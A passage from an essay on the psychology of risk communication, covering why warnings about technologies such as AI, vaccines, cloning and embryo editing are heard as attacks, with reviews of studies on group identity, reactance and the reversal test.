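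The heavy reliance on American participants is another weakness. Kahan's team developed the statements by interviewing Americans, and Mary Douglas herself thought they had an American feel. Critics had already complained that an earlier set of scales failed when researchers translated it into languages such as Swedish, and Kahan expects that his own would fail too. He replies that a Swede or a Brazilian has no reason to react like an American to a sentence about American welfare cheats, so researchers must write new statements for each country. The disputes will also differ between countries. Hierarchical people in England, for example, need not share hierarchical Americans' attitude to guns.

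This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If the scales fail in Sweden, a defender can say the researchers chose the wrong statements. A fair test would fix the statements and the beliefs about risk they should predict before anyone collects the data.

Some cultural theorists think that values belong to institutions rather than to people, so the same woman might play down a danger at her factory and worry about it at her child's school. Kahan doubts this, but suggests testing it by randomly assigning people to different settings and seeing whether their beliefs about risk change. When he wrote, he knew of nobody who had tried it.

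### When a technology becomes a group marker

A technology becomes a group marker when people can tell which side someone is on from her opinion of it. Climate change has become a group marker in the United States, and the sociologist Aaron McCright compared it to abortion in Science News. The experiments suggest several conditions that make a technology more likely to become one.

A technology may involve something a group admires or resents. For many Americans with hierarchical values, guns symbolise the role of father and protector, so a claim that guns are dangerous sounds like a criticism of men in that role. The proposed response to a risk may also offend one group, as compulsory vaccination offends people who dislike government mandates. Or people may see the argument as part of a familiar conflict between groups. In the HPV experiment, opinions divided less when the experts' values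 didn't suggest that the vaccine set one group against another, even though the experts still disagreed.

*A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) compares the hepatitis B and HPV vaccines. Both viruses can spread through sex and cause cancer. American states had required children to have the hepatitis B vaccine with little political conflict, and most parents heard about it from their doctors. The HPV vaccine was introduced as a vaccine for girls while its manufacturer was campaigning for states to make it compulsory, so many parents first heard about it from political news. This is only one pair of cases, and the vaccines differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a subject connected with sex and children need not divide people by party.

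Most technologies never become markers of group identity. Few people could guess a stranger's politics from her opinion of antibiotics, X-rays or refrigerators, although all of these can do harm. Kahan and colleagues warned that nanotechnology might become politically divisive, as nuclear power had, but added that their results did not mean this was inevitable. Nanotechnology has since remained a minor subject in American politics, even though a few sentences about it were enough to divide people in an experiment.

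## Why a warning is heard as an attack or as total opposition

A warning about a technology can cause offence even if the technology never becomes a political marker, because it still has makers, users and critics. A listener may come to hear a statement of risk as hostile in at least five ways. She may take it as opposition to the technology, resist it because it comes from an outsider, attribute it to bias or bad motives, feel accused of doing wrong, or resent the restriction it seems to threaten. Psychologists have mostly studied these reactions separately and on topics other than technology.

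### Arguments as votes

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in his 2007 essay *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed shops that could legally sell banned products. Yudkowsky thought there were excellent arguments for the idea, but he remarked that some poor, badly educated mother of five would buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis and die. He meant this as a prediction, but some people took it as an argument for regulation.

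In *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that people treat a political argument as a battle. He writes that "arguments are soldiers", meaning that people feel they must support every argument on their own side and attack every argument on the other. Admitting that their own policy has a drawback then feels like treachery. He thinks people evolved to argue this way because being on the wrong side of a political dispute could once get them killed, but he presents no evidence for this.

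Yudkowsky separates questions of fact from questions of policy. Engineers either can or cannot switch off a given AI system, so most of the good evidence should support the same answer. Building the system will have many consequences, and there is no reason for them all to be good or all to be bad. An honest supporter should therefore be able to name some drawbacks. According to a summary of another of his essays, *Blue or Green on Regulation?*, both sides are often right that following the other's advice would have terrible consequences. A policy's drawbacks can far outweigh its benefits, so he does not conclude that the best policy lies halfway between the two sides.

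A for-or-against scale combines separate questions about AI, such as whether serious harm is likely, whether the benefits are large, whether the government should restrict it, and whether its developers have been careless. Yes-or-no answers to these four questions can be combined in 16 ways, but the scale has only two sides. Listeners may count someone who thinks AI is dangerous but also valuable, carefully developed and best left unregulated as an opponent as soon as she mentions the danger.

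Guessing a speaker's side from a single remark is often reasonable. Suppose 30 people in a group of 100 want to ban a technology, and 60% of them mention a certain risk when the subject comes up, compared with 10% of the other 70. Then 25 people mention the risk and 18 of them want a ban, so a listener who assumes that anyone mentioning it wants a ban will be right 72% of the time. The other seven may feel misunderstood. If four of them stop mentioning the risk for that reason, 18 of the remaining 21 want a ban, and the assumption is right 86% of the time.

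Strong enthusiasm can make it even harder to keep the questions separate. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Affective Death Spirals*, starts from the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone with one good quality has others. He compares intense enthusiasm to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each good thought about a cause sets off more. If each thought prompts k others on average, and k is less than 1, the first one leads to 1/(1 − k) thoughts in total, which is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the process has no natural limit. An enthusiast in this state may believe that AI is useful and safe and that its developers are wise, all for the same reason, so a doubt about safety seems to threaten the other beliefs too. Yudkowsky offers this as an analogy, without measurements. He writes about enthusiasm, but dislike could presumably build up in the same way.

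The essays rest on observation and argument. The closest experimental evidence comes from earlier experiments in which texts about a technology's risks also lowered its perceived benefits. But those researchers measured what readers thought of each technology and never asked readers what they thought the writer wanted. The reaction in Yudkowsky's anecdote may also have come from his added remark that the dead woman's orphans would weep on national television, which is the sort of image a campaigner for regulation might use.

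### Criticism from outsiders

People also take criticism of their group better from a fellow member than from an outsider, which psychologists call the intergroup sensitivity effect. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, asked Australians to read a script in which a speaker, described as either Australian or foreign, made positive or negative comments about Australia. Participants tolerated criticism from an Australian surprisingly well but became defensive when it came from a foreigner. University students reacted the same way to criticism of students. A further experiment suggested that this was because participants saw insiders' criticism as more legitimate and more constructive.

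Hornsey and Imani, in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, tested whether foreign critics of Australia meet defensiveness because they know less about the country. They varied how much experience the critic had of Australia and found that it made no difference. In a 2004 University of Queensland press release, Matthew Hornsey said that foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met as much defensiveness as those who had never been there. If AI developers react similarly, an outside critic will not win them over just by learning how the systems work.

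People seem to react to the apparent motive of someone who criticizes their group, rather than simply disliking hearing from outsiders. Adelman and Verkuyten note in *Rules of engagement* that earlier research found people equally open to praise of their group from insiders and outsiders. Reviewing the research in *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect*, Tan (2016) explains that people tend to assume an insider wants to improve the group and an outsider wants to hurt it. Insiders can lose their advantage if they have only just joined or do not seem committed, or if the group feels under threat. In three experiments reported in *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism*, threatened people became more suspicious of critics on their own side and no longer treated them better than outsiders. Developers who think the public has turned against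 them might therefore be as wary of a worried colleague as of a stranger.

Tan ran experiments with groups of "overestimators" and "underestimators" in a dot-counting task. These groups had no history, but participants in the ordinary conditions still responded better to criticism from their own group, so past experience of the other group cannot be the whole explanation.

Many of the early studies were too small to be reliable. In *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* (2021), Thürmer and McCrea ran a larger, preregistered experiment. They found the effect again, and it was even larger among bystanders, who belonged to neither the critic's group nor the criticised one. FORRT lists this experiment as the only replication of *Beyond motivated reasoning*, an earlier study of hostile reactions to outsiders, and as a successful one. Thürmer and McCrea also carried out that earlier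 study, so the replication was not independent.

Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025), in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, extended the research to 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan. Each participant read four critical comments, two about their own country and two about another. In each pair, one comment supposedly came from a citizen of the criticised country and one from a foreigner. Participants rated the comment and its writer, then decided how many lottery tickets, from none to 12, the writer deserved. They received five tickets plus half the number they gave the writer, so a participant who gave the writer none gave up six tickets they could have had.

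People in Canada, Japan and China reacted worse to foreigners who criticised their country than to fellow citizens who did, especially in China. Canadian and Japanese participants, but not Chinese participants, also reacted worse to foreign critics than to domestic ones when the country being criticised was not their own. Defending one's own group doesn't explain this second reaction, so some people may be enforcing a social rule against criticising other people's groups. If so, a public with no stake in AI might also disapprove when an outsider criticises AI developers.

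*Data from Message Source Effects on Rejection and Costly Punishment of Criticism* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2025) reports that earlier studies had found large effects on people's ratings, typically with d between 0.63 and 1.0. The effect on behaviour was smaller, with d at about 0.27 in one study. The comments were also much harsher than most warnings. One called the people of a country "dim-witted" and another said that they "cannot be trusted". People may react less strongly to a calm statement of risk than to such insults. Insiders also wrote "we", while outsiders wrote "they". Someone who writes "we" includes herself in the criticism, which may account for some of the tolerance she receives.

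Criticism from insiders can hurt more than criticism from outsiders. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* describes an experiment by Rösler and colleagues in which people reacted more strongly and more defensively when their own group judged them personally in a negative way than when another group made the same judgment. Similarly, an engineer may tolerate a colleague's criticism of the industry but be more upset when he criticizes her own work.

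One experiment tested the effect with a medical technology, although the message urged people to use it rather than warning against it. Thürmer and McCrea (2022), in *The vaccination rift effect*, asked 1,170 Austrians to read a comment urging people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. The comment was attributed either to a vaccinated person or to an unvaccinated person who promised to get vaccinated soon. The table shows how constructive readers thought the writer's motives were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

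| Readers | Unvaccinated writer | Vaccinated writer |
|---|---|---|
| All readers | 4.08 | 3.57 |
| Unvaccinated readers | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| Fully vaccinated readers | 5.23 | 4.98 |

Across all readers, the effect size (d) was 0.28. The vaccinated writer's comment also made readers feel more threatened than the unvaccinated writer's did (d = 0.30). But the writer's status did not affect how many people asked for information about where to get vaccinated, about 16% in both groups. Thürmer and McCrea did not preregister the experiment. Readers may also have had good reason to trust the unvaccinated writer more, because someone who had put off the vaccine and then changed his mind had probably considered the arguments against it.

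### Disagreement taken for bias or malice

In the Austrian experiment, ratings of the writer's motives differed much more with the reader's vaccination status than with the writer's. Unvaccinated readers rated the same writer about 2.5 points lower than fully vaccinated readers did, while changing the writer's status moved either group's ratings by less than half a point. Vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ in many ways, and the comment asked only the unvaccinated to do something, so these figures do not prove that disagreement lowered the ratings. They do fit other findings in psychology that people assume those who disagree with them are biased or mean harm.

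In *When Disagreement Gets Ugly* (2008), Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin found that participants saw people who disagreed with them as biased, which helped explain why they preferred to confront them. In further experiments, participants who were led to see an opponent as biased responded more combatively. Other people then judged those who responded combatively to be biased and less worthy of cooperation. Kennedy and Pronin describe the result as a spiral. For example, a developer might respond to a critic's mild warning by calling him an alarmist. The critic might then conclude that she is defending her salary and phrase his next warning as an accusation.

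The accusation of bias is sometimes fair. People who start with different beliefs can reasonably lose confidence in each other's judgement, as in the earlier example of the doubtful listener and the worried listener. But a biased person can still mean well, so a listener has to make a second inference to get from "he is wrong" to "he wants to hurt us".

Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges studied how people make that inference in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (2014), which reports five studies with 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. People said their own side took part in the conflict more out of love for its members than hatred of the other side, and that the opposite was true of their opponents. The difference shrank when the researchers offered Americans money for accurate answers about the other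 party, so some participants may have been expressing hostility they did not entirely believe in, or answering without much thought.

These studies are only loosely comparable to disputes about technology. They asked about political and violent conflicts, not about why someone mentions a danger, and in a violent conflict some people on the other side may really be full of hatred. A developer might say that she works on AI to cure diseases and that her critics campaign because they hate progress, while her critics might say that they act out of love for their children and that she acts out of love for money. In *Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?*, Yudkowsky argues that people who make such judgements blame an offensive act on an evil character without asking what the other person believed about the situation. For example, a critic who thinks that AI could kill everyone may want it stopped without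 hating anybody.

### Reproach and restriction

A warning can imply a moral judgement even when the speaker avoids making one. If a technology could do terrible harm, the people who keep building it may be doing something wrong, and they can draw that conclusion themselves. Julia Minson and Benoît Monin studied resentment of this kind of judgement in *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012) by examining meat eaters' opinions of vegetarians.

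In their first study, Minson and Monin asked meat eaters to write down words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% included negative ones. The more a participant expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative the words. That was only a correlation, so in a second study they had some participants say how vegetarians would judge meat eaters' morals before rating vegetarians, and had others do so afterwards. Those who thought about the judgement first rated vegetarians less favourably. They were reacting to a reproach they had imagined, since no vegetarian had criticised them.

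The studies dealt with diet, and developers may not feel the same. Meat eaters are a large majority and share their habit with almost everyone they know, while developers have chosen an unusual job and may have thought a good deal about its ethics. A developer who has already considered the danger and decided that her work reduces it may not feel accused by a warning, while one who has avoided the question may find it more uncomfortable.

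People can also object to a warning because they expect it to take away a freedom. The psychologist Jack Brehm called this reactance in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). When someone believes she is free to do something and another person threatens that freedom, she becomes motivated to get it back. She may do the forbidden thing, want it more than before, or turn against the person who made the threat. Brehm expected a stronger reaction when the freedom was important and when the threat was severe.

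Brehm and his colleagues tested reactance by asking students to rate several records and promising that they could keep one. When students learned that one record was no longer available, they tended to find it more attractive. Later researchers worked mostly with persuasive messages. Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies supported the view that reactance combines anger with critical thoughts about the message.

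In the 1970s, Michael Mazis and colleagues tested the idea after the Miami area banned detergents containing phosphates, which pollute water. They compared shoppers there with shoppers in Tampa, who could still buy the detergents. The Miami shoppers thought more highly of phosphate detergents than the Tampa shoppers did. But the researchers could not assign people to cities at random, and the Miami shoppers may have found that the replacements cleaned less well.

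Unlike solution aversion, reactance does not depend on disliking the remedy. A person objects to losing the choice, and may do so even if she would have made the same choice herself. A developer might have planned to delay a release for more testing and still resent an outsider who tells her that she must. A plain statement of risk does not tell anyone what to do, so it provokes reactance only if the listener infers a restriction. This could happen easily when a restriction is already in the news, as during the Austrian vaccine study, when the government announced that vaccination would become compulsory.

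### A developer hears a warning

Suppose a philosophy professor tells an engineer who builds AI systems, "Advanced AI could become impossible to switch off." He has said nothing about her, her company or what anyone should do.

The engineer has often heard this sentence from people who want AI development to stop, so she takes it as opposition to AI. She replies that AI will help doctors find new drugs, which may be true but has nothing to do with whether anyone could switch the system off. She has also noticed that the professor has never trained an AI system. When a colleague raised the same problem last week, she treated it as a fault to fix, but from the professor it sounds like an attack on her profession.

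She thinks he is wrong, and wonders whether he has read too much science fiction or has a book to sell. Then it occurs to her that, if he were right, she would be helping to build something that could kill her children. He has not called her reckless, but she feels as though he has. She thinks of the licences and bans that people like him might demand, and becomes angry about losing the freedom to do her work. By now she hears his warning as something like "You are reckless, and somebody should stop you."

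The evidence for this sequence is uneven. Experiments with warnings about technologies support only part of the first reaction, the shift from "risky" to "not very useful". The vaccine experiment comes closest to testing her reaction to an outsider and her suspicion of his motives. The idea that she feels morally accused comes from research on vegetarians, and the idea that she resents an implied restriction mainly from research on consumer choices and persuasive messages. No experiment described above followed the same listener through all five reactions.

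She doesn't need to have all five reactions, or have them in this order. Any one could be enough to make her hear hostility. If each had a one in five chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The real figure would be lower because the reactions probably aren't independent. Someone who distrusts the professor's motives, for example, will more readily hear a reproach. Still, misunderstanding could be common even if each of its causes were fairly rare.

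### A worried listener hears a reassurance

The engineer later tells a teacher who campaigns for a pause in AI development, "The chance of today's AI escaping human control is very low." The teacher takes this to mean that AI is good and that companies should carry on as they are. But the engineer might favour strict rules for future systems, which would be consistent with what she said.

The engineer is also an outsider to the campaign. People accept praise from outsiders fairly readily, but to somebody who has spent her weekends warning others, a reassurance implies that she and her friends have been frightening people for nothing. The same sentence from a fellow campaigner might have sounded like a useful correction.

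The teacher then remembers who pays the engineer. This is a fair concern, because the engineer's salary gives her a reason to believe that her products are safe, whether or not she notices its effect. The engineer had similar grounds for caution about the professor because of his book. In both cases, the financial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it does not show that the statement is false or that the speaker is lying.

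If the teacher hears a moral reproach, it would be that she has been irresponsible, perhaps by giving her pupils nightmares about a danger that barely exists. A statement that a risk is low does not stop her from doing anything, so reactance should be weaker than it was for the engineer, unless she hears the sentence as "leave this to us". She may then feel that companies are taking away her freedom to refuse a technology that will affect her whether she uses it or not. The Austrian vaccine study is closer to her situation than to the engineer's, because many of its unvaccinated readers probably distrusted the technology that the writer was recommending. But unlike the engineer, the writer was asking readers to do something.

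### When the warning is an attack

Some warnings are attacks, and accusations are common in disputes about AI. The wording often shows the difference. One way to check is to ask whether the claim would still be true if the most careful and generous people in the world had built the technology. "This system could become impossible to switch off" could still be true, because it depends mainly on how the system works, while "They don't care whether anyone can switch it off" is a claim about the people who built it. By this test, the insults in the experiments on outsiders are attacks, since they are only about a nation's character.

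Speakers who want a restriction often use words such as "must", "ban" or "before it is too late". Those trying to discredit a group tend to talk about all its members at once and claim to know their motives. Speakers also reveal their aim if they never say how likely the harm is or what evidence would make them less worried. Describing a particular fault, such as an untested shutdown switch, gives developers something to examine, even if they dislike the person who pointed it out.

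The same signs apply to reassurance. "Our tests found no sign that the model resists shutdown" is a claim about a system, whereas "Only people who know nothing about computers worry about this" attacks the people who worry.

Wording doesn't always show whether a speaker is warning or accusing. A hostile speaker can phrase an accusation as an innocent question, and a frightened one can shout without blaming anybody. Some sentences are both warnings and accusations, such as "The company released the model after its own testers failed to shut it down", which warns of a danger and accuses the company of ignoring it. An engineer at the company would be right to hear an accusation, but she would still need to find out whether the testers had failed to shut the model down.

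## Responses to warnings about human enhancement

In 1997, the bioethicist Leon Kass argued that disgust at a technology can be evidence against it. He was writing about human cloning, a few months after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Kass saw cloning as one form of the genetic engineering of the next generation, even though it copies a person instead of improving one. His essay became a standard reference in disputes about human enhancement.

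### Kass on disgust

The expanded version of Kass's essay, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), starts with the words people most often used about human cloning, such as "revolting" and "grotesque". Kass concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. In crucial cases, however, he thinks repugnance expresses a wisdom that nobody can fully put into words. His examples include eating human flesh, and incest between father and daughter even if both consent. People cannot completely explain their horror, but they do not conclude that it is a mistake. Someone who objected to incest only because of the genetic risks would seem to have missed the point.

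Kass puts cloning in the same category. He claims that it repels people because they sense a violation of things they rightly value, not because it is new. He therefore treats widespread horror as initial evidence that something is wrong, and argues that anyone who calls the horror timidity or superstition has to show that it is.

He also gives reasons, though he considers them incomplete. A clone might struggle with being a copy of someone who had already lived, parents would come to treat children as products of their own design, and trying to clone a person would be an unethical experiment on the child. Dolly's creators had transferred 277 nuclei into eggs to get one lamb, and animal experiments suggested a grave risk of deformities. This last reason is an ordinary warning, which people can accept without feeling disgust. Even someone who feels strong disgust can think that better methods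 will one day remove the risk.

Kass called for a ban on human cloning in his subtitle, so readers who took him to oppose it understood him correctly. They could still dispute his step from disgust at incest to disgust at cloning, because he gives no test for telling the crucial cases, where he thinks disgust is wise, from disgust that people later outgrow.

In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that disgust is a fear of contamination that comes from people's discomfort with having animal bodies that decay and die. People have repeatedly projected it onto groups they wanted to keep down, including Jews, women and gay men. She thinks indignation is a better basis for law, because an indignant person can name a wrong and others can check whether it happened. A defender of Leon Kass's appeal to disgust against cloning can reply that disgust may be unreliable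 about groups of people and still be right about cannibalism. But the defender then needs evidence other than disgust to show that cloning is more like the cannibalism case.

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) shows how hard it is to judge such warnings from history. In the early 1970s, Kass argued that new reproductive technologies would weaken the support that biological parenthood gives monogamous marriage. By 2023, IVF accounted for about 96,000 births in the United States, 2.6% of the total, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. A critic can say the unease came from unfamiliarity and went away with it. Kass thinks people have been "softened up", and quotes Dostoyevsky's line that man gets used to everything. Under either explanation, people would stop objecting, so it would be more informative to know whether the families turned out worse.

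### The reversal test

A friend once asked Kass whether he would defend asexual reproduction as natural if human beings had always reproduced that way and someone had just invented sex. Kass answered that the case was impossible, because only the lowest forms of life reproduce without sex, and sexuality helped to make animals social and intelligent.

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord built a general method on a similar question in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They suspected that much of the opposition to enhancement came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had a reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, unreliable service that other customers had. Of those with the unreliable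 service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

Suppose a cheap and medically safe drug would make everyone slightly more intelligent. A critic says that the overall consequences would be bad, because people would get bored more easily and invent deadlier weapons. The test then has four steps:

1. Ask her about a drug that would make everyone slightly less intelligent.
2. If she thinks that this drug would have good consequences, she passes, because she does not favour the status quo.
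3. If she thinks that it would also have bad consequences, she must believe that the present level of intelligence is better than the levels just above and below it.
4. Ask her why. If she has no good reason, she may be suffering from status quo bias.

A graph can show the reasoning behind the third step. Let V(x) be how good the consequences are when average intelligence is x, and let x₀ be today's average. The critic believes that V(x₀ + d) and V(x₀ − d) are both lower than V(x₀) for a small change d, which would make x₀ a local optimum, or a peak on the curve. If the curve were rising at x₀, a little more intelligence would improve matters, and if it were falling, a little less would. Most points on most curves are on a slope, so it would be a coincidence if today's average were at a peak.

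A critic who warns that smarter people would build deadlier weapons should also expect slightly duller people to build less deadly ones. She can reply that duller people would cure fewer diseases, but then she has to explain why the balance between weapons and cures is best at today's level of intelligence.

Bostrom and Ord consider four defences of the view that a human trait is best left at its current level. One is that evolution may already have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. They doubt that this applies to intelligence, because modern life demands more reading and abstract thought than life on the savanna did, and because evolution favours reproduction, which can conflict with welfare.

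The change may also cost more than it is worth. If everyone became four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious gain. The change may also be too risky, because a small chance of a very large loss can outweigh a likely benefit. Bostrom and Ord answer that unexpected benefits count too, and that a more intelligent population might be better at preventing other disasters, such as pandemics.

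Finally, the critic might say that people have duties only to those who will exist anyway, and so have no reason to create cleverer children. Bostrom and Ord reply that hardly anyone thinks it is acceptable to select embryos for severe intellectual disability, and that the reason for this may also favour selecting for higher intelligence.

Bostrom and Ord also offer a second version, the double reversal test. In it, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and people would surely take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear. Unless somebody acts, people will end up more intelligent than they were before the poison. Almost nobody would add fresh poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that people who would leave the water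 alone have accepted the consequences of enhancement, and so have strong reason to accept the same therapy even if there had never been any poison.

The test has limits, some of which Bostrom and Ord point out. It deals only with consequences, so it cannot refute someone who thinks that designing children is wrong however well they turn out. In the poison story, people would have to harm themselves to undo the enhancement, but refusing a drug harms nobody in the same way. The test is also weaker for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak. Some critics may also pass the test, such as the philosopher Michael Sandel, who objects to parents choosing their children's traits and seems to want parents to have less control than they have now. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they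 missed a way of meeting the burden of proof.

Kass would put the burden of justification on advocates of enhancement. He thinks people may be right to want human nature to stay as it is even if they cannot explain why, just as they may be right to condemn incest without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Bostrom and Ord are suspicious of a preference for the status quo that people cannot explain. They admit that opponents could accuse enthusiasts of a bias towards whatever is new, but their reversal test does not detect that bias. One way to check for it might be to ask an enthusiast whether she would still want an enhancement drug if it were an old remedy with the same side effects.

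The reversal test also does not apply to warnings about safety, because it assumes that the drug is safe. A doctor who fears that the drug causes strokes could object just as strongly to one that lowers intelligence and causes strokes. She is not claiming that people's current level of intelligence is ideal, and anyone who answers her with the reversal test has mistaken her safety warning for an objection to raising intelligence.

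### What people object to

In four studies, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve various traits. The participants were much less willing to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as how comfortable they felt with others, than traits such as concentration.

Participants who thought an enhancement morally acceptable were much more likely to want it legal, but moral acceptability did not strongly predict whether they would take it themselves. Someone who would never take a drug for shyness may therefore be happy for others to buy it. Participants became more interested in a drug when an advertising slogan presented it as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, and they no longer preferred to change less fundamental traits.

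Disgust seems to matter most when people have little other information. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues studied reactions to the idea of copying a human mind onto a computer, which nobody can do. People who valued purity or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned it more strongly. People who knew a lot of science fiction or were anxious about death were more approving.

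These are correlations, and people who already like such ideas may choose to read science fiction. Still, sensitivity to sexual disgust has no obvious connection with whether mind uploading would hurt anyone. The finding fits Nussbaum's view that disgust responds to something other than harm. Kass could accept it too, since he never thought disgust measured harm. In later experiments on brain implants, Mika Koverola, Laakasuo and colleagues found that people approved more of implants that relieved an ailment than of those that gave someone superhuman abilities (*Treatments approved, boosts eschewed*, 2022).

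The Pew Research Center asked Americans about enhancement in two large surveys, which are now mainly of historical interest. In 2016, 68% said that they were worried about editing babies' genes to reduce their risk of serious disease, and 69% about brain chips that improve thinking in healthy people. In Pew's 2022 report, 56% thought that widespread use of such chips would be a bad idea for society and 13% a good one. On gene editing for babies, 30% called it a good idea, 30% a bad one and 39% were unsure. Opinions differed more by religion than by party. In 2016, 64% of highly religious Americans thought that editing babies' genes would cross a line by meddling with nature, compared with 46% of all adults. Views on enhancement therefore did not yet mark group membership in the way that views on climate change did.

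*Human Enhancement Technologies*, a newer survey experiment by Immordino, Macis and colleagues, varied how a technology was described to 5,556 Americans. About 53% said they would adopt the technology described to them. That share fell by about five percentage points when the description presented the technology as enhancing people instead of restoring a lost ability, and by about as much when it mentioned severe side effects. The result doesn't show that fear of side effects is weak or unreasonable, since participants may have doubted the descriptions or expected doctors to manage the harm. But it suggests that calling a treatment an "enhancement" may put off as many people as warning that it has serious side effects.

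### What each side calls the other

In 2004, the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked several writers to name the world's most dangerous ideas. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human biological limits. He argued that equality might be its first victim, and that human traits are so closely linked that nobody could foresee the results of changing one. Readers can examine both warnings, but calling the movement one of the world's most dangerous ideas is a judgment of its supporters, and it probably drew more attention than his reasons did.

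Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, divided the field differently in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He used the term "bioconservatives" for people who generally oppose using technology to modify human nature, and named Kass, Fukuyama and the environmentalist Bill McKibben as examples. The label groups people who otherwise have little in common politically. Bostrom's definition excludes a scientist who would allow embryo editing after another 20 years of tests, so calling that scientist a bioconservative mistakes a request for delay for general opposition.

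Kass described the other side in harsher terms. He accused professional bioethicists of approving every medical innovation, said that eugenicists now advanced their goals in the name of freedom, and wrote, "Shallow are the souls that have forgotten how to shudder." Testifying for a ban on cloning in *Preventing a Brave New World*, he warned that producing cloned embryos would begin a "eugenic revolution". He also complained that defenders of cloning regarded their critics' concerns as irrational. Bostrom and Ord's charge of status quo bias is a politer way of calling critics irrational, but they also explain how critics can show that they are not biased.

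### Embryo editing in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on human embryos shows how people respond to such warnings when some of those giving them support the research. The subject has been sensitive since 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, work for which he went to prison. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in the United States and many other countries. Even so, several American startups have set out to make it possible. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that two of them, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, have since shut down. Preventive, in San Francisco, and Origin Genomics, in New York, were still pursuing it in 2026.

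On 1 June 2026, a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University posted a preprint on base editing in early human embryos. Base editing changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. According to Huxiu's *科学家精确编辑人类胚胎基因，引发“定制婴儿”争议* (2026), the team avoided the chromosome damage caused by older methods, but nearly 80% of the embryos became mosaics, with edits that differed from cell to cell. Egli said much laboratory work remained. He opposed using the technique except in extremely rare cases, such as when both partners have two copies of the same disease mutation and so cannot have an unaffected child together.

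Several scientists treated the paper as a step towards designer babies. In Victor Tangermann's *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (2026), the gene-editing researcher Alexis Komor calls the paper a gateway to enhancement, and Fyodor Urnov of the University of California, Berkeley, says it gives "baby improvers" a "how-to manual". Qubit's *Először módosították emberi embriók DNS-ét az újgenerációs, precíz génszerkesztési technológiával* (2026) reports a warning from the Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely that rich people could set up private laboratories for a few million dollars and produce very sick children.

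Egli had not endorsed improving babies. The team wrote that it chose the genes because researchers already knew them well from work on other cells, not because editing them in embryos looked medically promising. A critic who took the paper as support for enhancement would make the same mistake as a listener who takes "the risk is low" to mean "carry on". But the critics had grounds for concern. Nucleus Genomics, which offers predictions of embryos' future height and intelligence, supported the research, and its chief executive, Kian Sadeghi, called embryo editing a logical though distant next step for its customers. Other people can also use a method in ways its inventor does not want.

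Egli addressed the danger itself, arguing that only rigorous data can restrain reckless companies. He and his critics therefore agree that companies might misuse embryo editing, but disagree about whether publishing research makes this more or less likely. Nathan Treff, a co-author who works for Nucleus, also accepted that the technique was not ready, saying, "There's still work to do." Sadeghi added that nobody can currently edit intelligence, because thousands of genes affect it. This answers fears about enhancement with a fact, but it doesn't address Greely's concern about sick children, who could result from an attempt to prevent disease.

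The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge's criticism of Origin Genomics is a clearer example of a warning from a supporter. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), he says the company is giving people false hope and may make a mistake by rushing. He fears that such a mistake would set back the field and deprive families of treatments that might eventually help them. This concern suggests that he does not want embryo editing to stop for good.

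Cathy Tie, Origin's chief executive, says in the same article that the company is moving slowly, with independent oversight, and that "Safety must come first." She addresses the risk, but with a promise instead of evidence. She then says that if the technology can be proven safe, it would be unethical not to pursue the research. This would be an odd reply to Lovell-Badge, who wants the research done more carefully, but it makes sense as a reply to people who want it banned. NPR does not show which criticism she had in mind. Katie Hasson, who runs the watchdog group Center for Genetics and Society, also spoke to NPR's reporter and called some investors' vision of engineered humans "horrifying".

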